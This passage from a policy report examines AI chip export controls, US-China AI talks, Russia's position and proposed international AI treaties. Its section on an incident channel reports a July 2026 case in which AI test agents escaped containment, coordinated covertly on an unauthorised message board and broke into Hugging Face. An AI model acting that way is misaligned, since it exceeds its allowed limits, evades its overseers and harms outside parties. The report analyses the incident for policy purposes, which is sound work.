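Not all of the approved chips have been delivered. The House committee's records mark these orders "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent bring in their first H200s under its own import licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200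 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite the approvals. Reuters reported that month that a Chinese university with deep military ties, which is on the Entity List, had bought H200s in October.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese companies. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed had also smuggled chips to China. The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the next month, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Teter, however, testified that Nvidia made the decision to block sales in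 October 2025. He also said that Nvidia may not have told its other customers in South-East Asia, so some of them may have kept supplying Megaspeed. The Justice Department took over the case late in 2025, and Singapore and Malaysia have opened their own inquiries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The case became a political crisis on 29 October 2026, when The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset who had a close relationship with Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On the same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian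 companies on the Entity List.

The espionage claim remains an allegation. China denies that Alice Huang is a spy, and Reuters has not been able to reach her. According to the Chinese state media report *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (Global Times, 2026), US Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion.

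Jensen Huang testified to House leaders behind closed doors on 1 December and to the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China, and that he had given Alice Huang no confidential information. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had accepted in the closed session that some chips had ended up in China anyway, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Both statements can be true, but American export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them, so investigators will concentrate on what Nvidia chose not to find out.

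Mast accused Huang of "a willful blindness" to the security risks of his chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to run software that can reveal where their chips are. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly unworkable.

### The limit on remote access

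Besides smuggling, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting Nvidia's best chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips while demand in China fell, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia during the trade truce, the Commerce Department published a rule restricting remote access to advanced American chips. It took effect three days later, as the leaders met in Shenzhen. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China, Russia or other countries under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That is about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote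 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take more than eight years on 750 chips.

Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its Chinese customers between connected sites. Owners of chips that are already installed also need a licence to start renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, is exempt. A developer could still rent 750 chips from each of many unconnected providers, but training one model across them would be slow and conspicuous.

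The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had earlier advised that selling computing power was a service outside its rules, and had backed a bill to give it that authority. The Bureau now claims that its 2023 rule already forbade such rentals. If a court agreed, companies that thought their contracts were lawful could face penalties for years of past business.

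The politics are unusual as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for its delay over Megaspeed. After the trip to Asia, he said that the proper restrictions were now in place and that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

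Companies reacted within days. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Blackwell chips. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers, because the same rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

### The bills in Congress

Trump could undo the November rule as easily as he approved the H200. Congress wants to write limits into law, and Huang's troubles have weakened the main opponent of that effort. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The status below is as of 4 December 2026.

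| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or inventory monitoring | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Give allies a period to negotiate limits on chip-making machines, after which American limits would apply to their companies directly | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
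| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House, not yet law |

The Blackwell ban may change before the final text appears. Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe the ban in an earlier draft as permanent. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the AI Overwatch Act began as a milder bill giving Congress 30 days to block a licence, and that a House committee approved that version 42 to 2 in January.

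ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron won one concession on the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have forbidden them to service restricted machines already in China, but they will now need American permission instead. Trump has said repeatedly that China should not have Blackwell chips, so he may have little objection to that ban. The MATCH Act, however, would anger the Dutch and Japanese governments, and he would have to enforce it against them. The tracking that the Chip Security Act requires could also help verify an international agreement on AI.

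### Do the controls slow China or protect Huawei?

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most. Moonshot's lease supports this, because a company with enough good Chinese chips would be unlikely to pay $150 million to rent American ones abroad. Huawei's production has been relatively small. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

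If Huawei meets that plan, its 2026 output of the 910C will have a combined TPP of about 7.2 billion. The 879,868 American chips that Washington approved for sale to China in about five months would have added at least 13.9 billion, nearly twice as much, and the 3.4 million requested would have added more than seven times Huawei's total.

Huang and others reply that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market where it can earn money, improve its chips and set standards that other countries later adopt. Evidence from 2026 also supports this argument. In August, James reported that Chinese-made chips already dominated the country's market when the first H200s arrived, and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October, so some demand remains.

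Beijing, like Washington, has protected Huawei from American competition. It discouraged purchases of the H20, delayed the H200 and then admitted it one licence at a time. It would probably have kept much of the market for Chinese companies even if Washington had lifted every restriction. This weakens Huang's argument, because American companies can take customers from Huawei only to the extent that Beijing allows. It also gives his opponents less reason for alarm about the approvals, since Beijing was never likely to admit 3.4 million chips.

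The dispute also mixes two kinds of control that have different effects. Banning chip sales to China gives Huawei more customers, while banning sales of chipmaking machines limits how many chips SMIC can make for it. Huawei already has more potential buyers than chips, so extra machines would help it more than extra customers. The MATCH Act is therefore the more important bill for China's computing power in the next few years, although the ban on Blackwell sales gets more attention. Over a decade, Huang's argument is stronger, because a guaranteed market also gives Chinese companies money to develop their own machines.

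### Russia's position

Russia has no equivalent of Huawei. Russian chip designers relied on TSMC to make their processors until Taiwan joined the sanctions in 2022. Mikron, Russia's largest chipmaker, makes chips with features of about 90 nanometres, a technology from the early 2000s, and cannot produce a competitive AI chip.

In Russia, the state-controlled bank Sber makes the GigaChat models, and the internet company Yandex makes its own family. Both families are useful in Russian but well behind the leading American and Chinese systems. Some Russian models are built on Chinese ones that anyone can download. Yandex said in early 2025 that it had trained its best model at the time starting from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and T-Bank built models on Qwen too. Starting from a finished model saves most of the computing power needed to train one from scratch, but it leaves Russian developers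 dependent on what Chinese companies choose to publish.

Russia gets its hardware from old stock, smuggling and whatever China will sell. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $300 million, between April and August that year. At eight chips each, that is nearly 8,900 chips, a large number to smuggle but a tiny one by the standards of frontier developers. Together they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in about nine months.

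China is an unreliable substitute supplier of chips for Russia. At the end of 2024 Putin ordered his government and Sber to develop AI cooperation with China, and the two countries promised further cooperation in May 2026. But Huawei cannot meet demand for its chips at home, so Russian buyers would have to compete with Alibaba and ByteDance. Large Chinese companies also have reason to fear secondary sanctions.

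American relief could help Russia fairly quickly, because most chip controls are regulations that an administration can rewrite without a vote. Russian companies could then rent computing power abroad within weeks and buy chips at normal prices. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion before buildings and power, about a quarter of what Russia spent on shells in 2025. Russia would then have half as many chips as Colossus had in early 2025. It would be a customer of American companies rather than a third AI power. The AI Overwatch Act could also block sales of the best chips to Russia if Russia counts as a country of concern under the act, as it already does under the Commerce Department's rules.

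### Pax Silica and the Gulf

Washington also uses its chip export licences to distribute computing power among its partners. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on cooperation in minerals, chips and AI infrastructure among trusted countries. It does not entitle signatories to chips. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026, and India in February. The Netherlands took part in the launch without signing.

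In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there. The Commerce Department's first approvals, in November 2025, authorised up to 35,000 advanced Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company.

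G42 had to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments before Microsoft bought a stake in it in 2024. This is stronger evidence of a bloc than signing a declaration, because G42 gave up an existing partner to get American chips.

American export controls also apply to partner countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also requires them for the United Arab Emirates, except in deals between preapproved organisations. Singapore and the Emirates therefore need American permission even though they signed Pax Silica. In the first five countries, companies headquartered in the United States need no licence if their suppliers file monthly reports, so an American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than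 a Malaysian company can.

This steers the computing power in those countries towards American owners, who answer to American law. It also forces middle powers to choose between customers. Malaysia's data centres grew largely on Chinese demand, and the government has said they will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. If they drop their Chinese customers, they will need others to fill the space, and the companies with the most money to do so are American.

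## What the three governments have agreed about AI

The United States and China have discussed the dangers of AI on and off since 2024 and have published a few modest commitments. Trump and Xi talked about keeping AI under human control when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the new American limits on renting chips took effect. Russia takes no part in these talks.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

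Joe Biden and Xi made the first commitment in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They signed nothing, but both governments' published accounts of the meeting included an agreement that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had been asking China to make this promise, as Britain, France and the United States had in 2022.

The promise covers the decision to launch, but AI could influence that decision without making it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles approaching, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If an AI system had presented the same error as a confident assessment, with a list of targets for a counter-attack, a human would still have decided, but with less reason to doubt the warning. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the promise, because neither can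 see inside the other's command centres. The promise also required little change from either country, since neither was known to want an automatic launch system.

Russia has not publicly matched the US-Chinese statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which was built to pass on launch orders if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders. Russian officers have said the system remains in service. Most accounts say a small crew in a bunker would still have to act before any missile flew.

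### How the talks restarted

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI on 14 May 2024, but they produced no substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May 2026 (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

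China and the United States began their new talks on AI during the eighth round of their trade negotiations in September. China's commerce ministry called the session their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent leads for the United States, and his counterpart is He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles trade.

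This arrangement gives the talks senior attention, but it also makes them vulnerable to disputes over tariffs and soybeans. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington to protest US weapons sales to Taiwan. If the trade truce collapses in January 2027, the AI dialogue could be suspended too.

### The September agreement in two versions

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Late on the last evening, the White House published its list of results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints. China followed within hours with its official list of eight points, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives in English.

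| Subject | White House | Xinhua, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | "The two countries established" | "The two sides agree on the establishment of" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
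| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | The leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'" | No such point |

The sentences are otherwise so alike that officials must have settled most of the wording together, so the remaining differences look deliberate. The Chinese-language list, published by Xinhuanet, uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout.

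Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the name Super Intelligence. Asked about it, China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The White House had published this as an agreement, but the ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed. That is a reason for caution about later American accounts of what Xi accepted in private.

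The name makes little practical difference as long as both governments mean AI in general, but it would matter in a binding text. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that do not yet exist, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that no "SI incident" had taken place.

The two governments disagree more deeply about what the talks are for. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two days after the lists came out, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an important pathway for AI to benefit everyone and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global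 governance*). Washington therefore wants a private arrangement between the two governments, while Beijing presents the talks as a step towards rules for all countries.

### Did the November exchange take place?

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

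Even rivals could benefit from exchanging testing practices. If a Chinese laboratory learned how an American one checks whether a model will help make a biological weapon, both countries would be safer. But the best tests also reveal what a developer is worried about, and sometimes how to make a model behave dangerously. Bessent spoke only of what he expected, and neither government has published a list of practices to share.

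Whether the promised exchange happened depends on what counts as one. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had taken it to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments kept their promise, because Trump and Xi discussed AI there. But the promise on the Chinese list was for a session of the dialogue itself, and accounts of the summit mention no delegations, agenda or results for one. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session before the end of November.

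On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not specify their content, a date or a method, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead in AI. But he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. The two positions are compatible if Trump objects to rules written by many governments but not to a deal between two.

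Some analysts doubt that Beijing is in a hurry. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, said that Xi's goal at the three Trump-Xi summits of 2026 was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking" (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026)). A dialogue without deadlines would suit that goal, and could also suit Washington, which wants to keep its lead while avoiding an accident.

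### The unwritten understanding on military decisions

Bessent gave the most striking account of Shenzhen in a television interview on 20 November. He described the same understanding in more than one way, and the differences matter:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

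The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports all three versions. The first would cover a drone that chooses its own target in a trench. The other two would not, because a single drone strike is not a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used in 2024. An officer who presses a button to approve 200 targets that a computer has selected is involved, but may control very little.

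The two governments left this understanding out of every written statement they released after the talks, VOA reports. Xi did speak of guarding against the risks of AI and ensuring that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had used almost the same words at the White House in September, according to Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House* (2026). Both statements are about AI in general and do not mention military decisions.

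Bessent was in Shenzhen with Trump, so he probably reported something that was said. But the American claim about the term Super Intelligence shows that Washington can describe a polite nod from Xi as an agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies. Without defined limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An army that adopts AI mainly for speed has a strong motive to interpret "involved" loosely, and this applies equally to American and Chinese forces.

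### What an incident channel would do

The incident channel is the most practical item in the September agreement, but neither government has defined an incident. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it is unclear what would justify a call or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Bessent has mentioned AI agents that nobody can control, and criminals or terrorists who obtain the means to make cyber or biological weapons.

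An accident in July 2026 helps to explain how the channel might work. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, step by step. From 11 to 13 July, agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models published and downloaded by developers all over the world. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, as it explained in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported the same month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

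The attackers' owner and the victim were both American, so Washington would have had no obvious reason to call Beijing. Suppose instead that the agents had broken into ModelScope, a similar site run by the Chinese company Alibaba. The channel might then work like this:

1. Alibaba's engineers notice intruders coming from American servers and tell the Chinese authorities.
2. OpenAI searches its records and finds that its agents were responsible.
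3. OpenAI tells the American government, and officials decide whether the matter is serious enough for an alert.
4. An American official calls a Chinese one, says that no government ordered the attack, and explains whether OpenAI has stopped the agents.
5. The Americans hand over the times of the attack, the internet addresses the agents used and the passwords they stole.
6. Chinese officials compare this with Alibaba's records, look for the same intruders elsewhere, and report back.

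Neither the United States nor China has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent and He set up the channel, so the first call would probably go from the Treasury to the vice-premier's office. Neither office specialises in malicious code, so technical staff would have to join quickly.

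Both sides would also want to hide a lot. If the agents had found an unknown flaw in widely used software, American officials might want to keep it secret, either until programmers had fixed it or so their own spies could use it. OpenAI would not want to reveal how capable its unreleased models were, or how its agents escaped a test meant to contain them. Chinese officials would hesitate to reveal how much of the intrusion they had missed, or to say which data they had lost, because that would tell Washington what was worth stealing.

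Secrecy is a problem because a call helps little unless the other side believes it. Suppose Beijing initially thinks an accident and a deliberate American attack are equally likely, and Washington would always call after an accident. If Washington would also falsely claim an accident after one in five deliberate attacks, a call raises Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If Washington would lie after four in five, the estimate rises only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 56%. Washington can make its account more believable by handing over records that Chinese engineers can check against their own, but those are among the records it would most like to keep secret.

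Timing is another weakness. OpenAI discovered that its agents were to blame a week after the real attack ended. In the hypothetical case, Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and hear nothing from Washington for a week. If they expected a call after every accident, the silence would make them more suspicious than if the channel did not exist. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing that the victim may call first to ask, and that "we are still checking" is an acceptable answer.

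A crisis channel also works only if both sides answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often treated contact as a reward for good relations, while Washington tends to see it as most necessary when relations are bad. According to Xinhua's September list, the two countries' armed forces have agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum might matter more than the Treasury's channel if an AI accident looked like the start of a war.

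### Russia's own AI diplomacy

The American and Chinese governments have not included Russia in their AI dialogue or the incident channel, but Russia has an older arrangement with the United States. In 2013 Barack Obama and Putin agreed that their countries could also use the centres that exchange missile launch warnings to warn each other about cyber incidents. The Obama administration reportedly used this route in October 2016 to tell Moscow to stop interfering in the American election. Russia received the message but denied interfering, and the dispute went on for years.

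Putin told Russian schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. His government adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in 2024, and he has since argued that Russia needs its own large language models as a matter of sovereignty. Russia's lack of chips and its reliance on Chinese models make that hard. Trump expressed the same idea after Shenzhen, when he said that "whoever wins SI wins" and described the United States and China as the only leading players (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)), which excludes Russia.

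Russia therefore does its AI diplomacy mostly in larger groups, where its vote counts as much as anyone's. One of them is BRICS, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. In July 2025 its leaders issued a statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro that put the United Nations at the centre of global rules, which is also China's position. But India and the Emirates have since signed the United States' Pax Silica declaration, so BRICS is not a bloc on AI either.

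China has a more ambitious proposal, a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai, which would coordinate rules and help poorer countries obtain AI systems and skills. Its premier, Li Qiang, put this forward at the city's annual AI conference in July 2025. Asia Times (2026) reports that at the July 2026 conference China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. These partnerships do not amount to membership of the new organisation, but they indicate who might join.

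Russia has good reasons to support such a body. It would get access to Chinese technology and a place in an organisation without the United States, after losing its place in most Western ones. But China would supply the headquarters and most of the computing power, so Russia would be a junior member of a Chinese organisation. Russia accepted a similar position in gas and machinery because it had few alternatives, and it has even fewer in AI.

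### How the three voted and signed

Votes and signatures are a somewhat better measure of agreement than speeches, which are a poor one. Since 2023, governments have considered several international texts on AI, none of which sets binding limits.

The UN General Assembly has passed yearly resolutions on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. The resolutions call for governments to discuss the problem but do not ban anything. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed by consensus to set up a scientific panel on AI, somewhat like the one on climate change, and a yearly dialogue between governments. The following February it voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members. Outside the UN, governments have met at summits on military AI in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña in Spain, and at broader AI summits such as those in Paris and New Delhi.

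| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution creating the AI panel, August 2025 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| UN vote appointing the panel, February 2026 | Against | For | For |
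| Military-AI summit, The Hague, February 2023 | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| Military-AI summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Absent |
| Military-AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Absent |
| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| AI summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

All three governments took the same side on two of the nine texts, the one on creating the UN panel and the New Delhi declaration. The New Delhi declaration is voluntary and mostly concerns sharing the benefits of AI, so it required little of anyone. The United States and China took the same side on four of the nine. Russia took a clear position on only five, which don't include the texts from Paris and the military summits. It agreed with China on three of those five and with the United States on three.

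Nine texts are far too few for a statistical argument, and a different selection would change the count, but the table is still hard to reconcile with a Chinese-Russian bloc on AI, let alone a bloc of all three countries. China's abstentions on autonomous weapons are typical of its approach. Since 2018 it has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.

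The United States has changed its position the most. It signed the summit statements at The Hague and Seoul under Biden, then refused to sign those in Paris and A Coruña under Trump. It also switched from supporting the resolution on autonomous weapons to opposing it with Russia, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against the UN panel's members. Russia did nothing to bring about the American change on autonomous weapons, which reflected Washington's general hostility to UN rules on AI.

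### Is shared refusal a form of alignment?

The case for calling the three governments a bloc rests on the effects of their positions. If the three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals all refuse binding limits on military AI, other governments face the same obstacle whether or not the three coordinated. Each refusal also reduces the diplomatic pressure on the others. When American diplomats vote against a resolution, Russian diplomats look less isolated, and Chinese diplomats can appear moderate by abstaining.

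But alignment in this report means cooperation, and these refusals required none. Russia says that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that talks belong in Geneva, under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. Decisions there need consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. The Trump administration dislikes global regulation, and China prefers UN bodies as long as they do not restrict its army. Each government would probably refuse binding limits even if the other two accepted them. Each also cites its rivals' weapons as a reason to avoid limits on its own, so part of the shared refusal comes from fear of one another.

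The three have not written a joint text on AI, as they did on international courts in Shenzhen, nor have they worked together to persuade other governments to vote no. Either would be a better sign of alignment than separate refusals. Arms treaties suggest that countries can refuse the same agreements for a long time without growing closer. None of the three has joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines or the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and since then Russia's relations with the United States have gone from cooperation to open hostility.

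## Proposed international AI agreements and who must join them

So far, neither the American-Chinese talks nor the UN resolutions limit what AI any country may build. Researchers outside government have designed agreements that would, but they disagree about which states must join, partly because they disagree about why a government would hold back when its rival might not.

### Race or restrain

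Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to build the most capable AI and restraining themselves. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| **United States races** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

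If China holds back, the United States does better by racing (10 instead of 6). If China races, the United States still does better by racing (4 instead of 2). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 4, although each would get 6 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Fear of an accident can change the result. Suppose any race has a probability *r* of ending in a disaster that ruins both countries, and leaders value that disaster at −30. Racing alone is then worth 10(1 − *r*) − 30*r*, which is less than 6 once *r* exceeds 10%. Each power would then prefer to hold back if the other does too. If the other is racing, a power still does worse by holding back, so each needs to know that its rival has stopped.

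Inspections can help even if leaders do not fear an accident. Suppose a power that races in secret has a probability *d* of being found out in time, after which both race openly and get 4. Cheating is then worth 10(1 − *d*) + 4*d*, or 10 − 6*d*, which is less than the 6 from complying once *d* exceeds two-thirds. Leaders who fear an accident more need to rely less on inspectors.

### Four designs

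Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the strictest proposal, a worldwide halt led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would start with the United States and its allies and offer advanced chips to countries that accept inspection. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" built into the chip supply in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty by threatening sabotage.

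The last two columns below are mostly inferences from how each design would work.

| Design | Who must take part | Who could wreck it | Alignment it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt led by Washington and Beijing | Both of them, then nearly every other state | Either leader by quitting, or an outsider with enough chips | A condominium of two powers |
| Chips in return for inspection | The United States and the allies that make chips and chipmaking machines | China, if it can make enough good chips itself | An American-led bloc that later comes to terms with its rivals |
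| Pause button | Every country that makes AI chips or hosts many of them | Any chipmaking country that refuses to add the controls | Broad cooperation on this one subject |
| Threat of sabotage | Nobody signs, but rivals must be able to reach each other's data centres | A power that hides or fortifies its projects | None, only a shared understanding among rivals |

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

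Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in a 2023 US order that has since been revoked. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the proposed limit to train its V3 model. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.

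The treaty would also ban research that reduces the computation needed to train general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would need slightly more than 10²⁴ after four years.

An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree to any decision, and either could veto the technical body that tracks chips and adjusts the limits. Other states could propose amendments, but the Council could change the treaty without their votes.

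Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to states that stayed out, though outsiders could still rent chips monitored by inspectors. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage or bomb its data centres, which the drafters justify as self-defence under the UN Charter. Many governments would dispute this, because the target would not have attacked anyone. A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. It is hard to imagine either leading power complying.

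Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Beijing would not accept it as a party to a treaty. The drafters suggest following the precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets in international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

The draft's rules on surprise inspections have a serious weakness. Each inspection would need the Council's unanimous approval, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Each could still use its own intelligence services, receive all the technical body's data and, if the evidence were credible, act alone. The two countries would therefore ultimately rely on threats against each other, much as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to do without a treaty.

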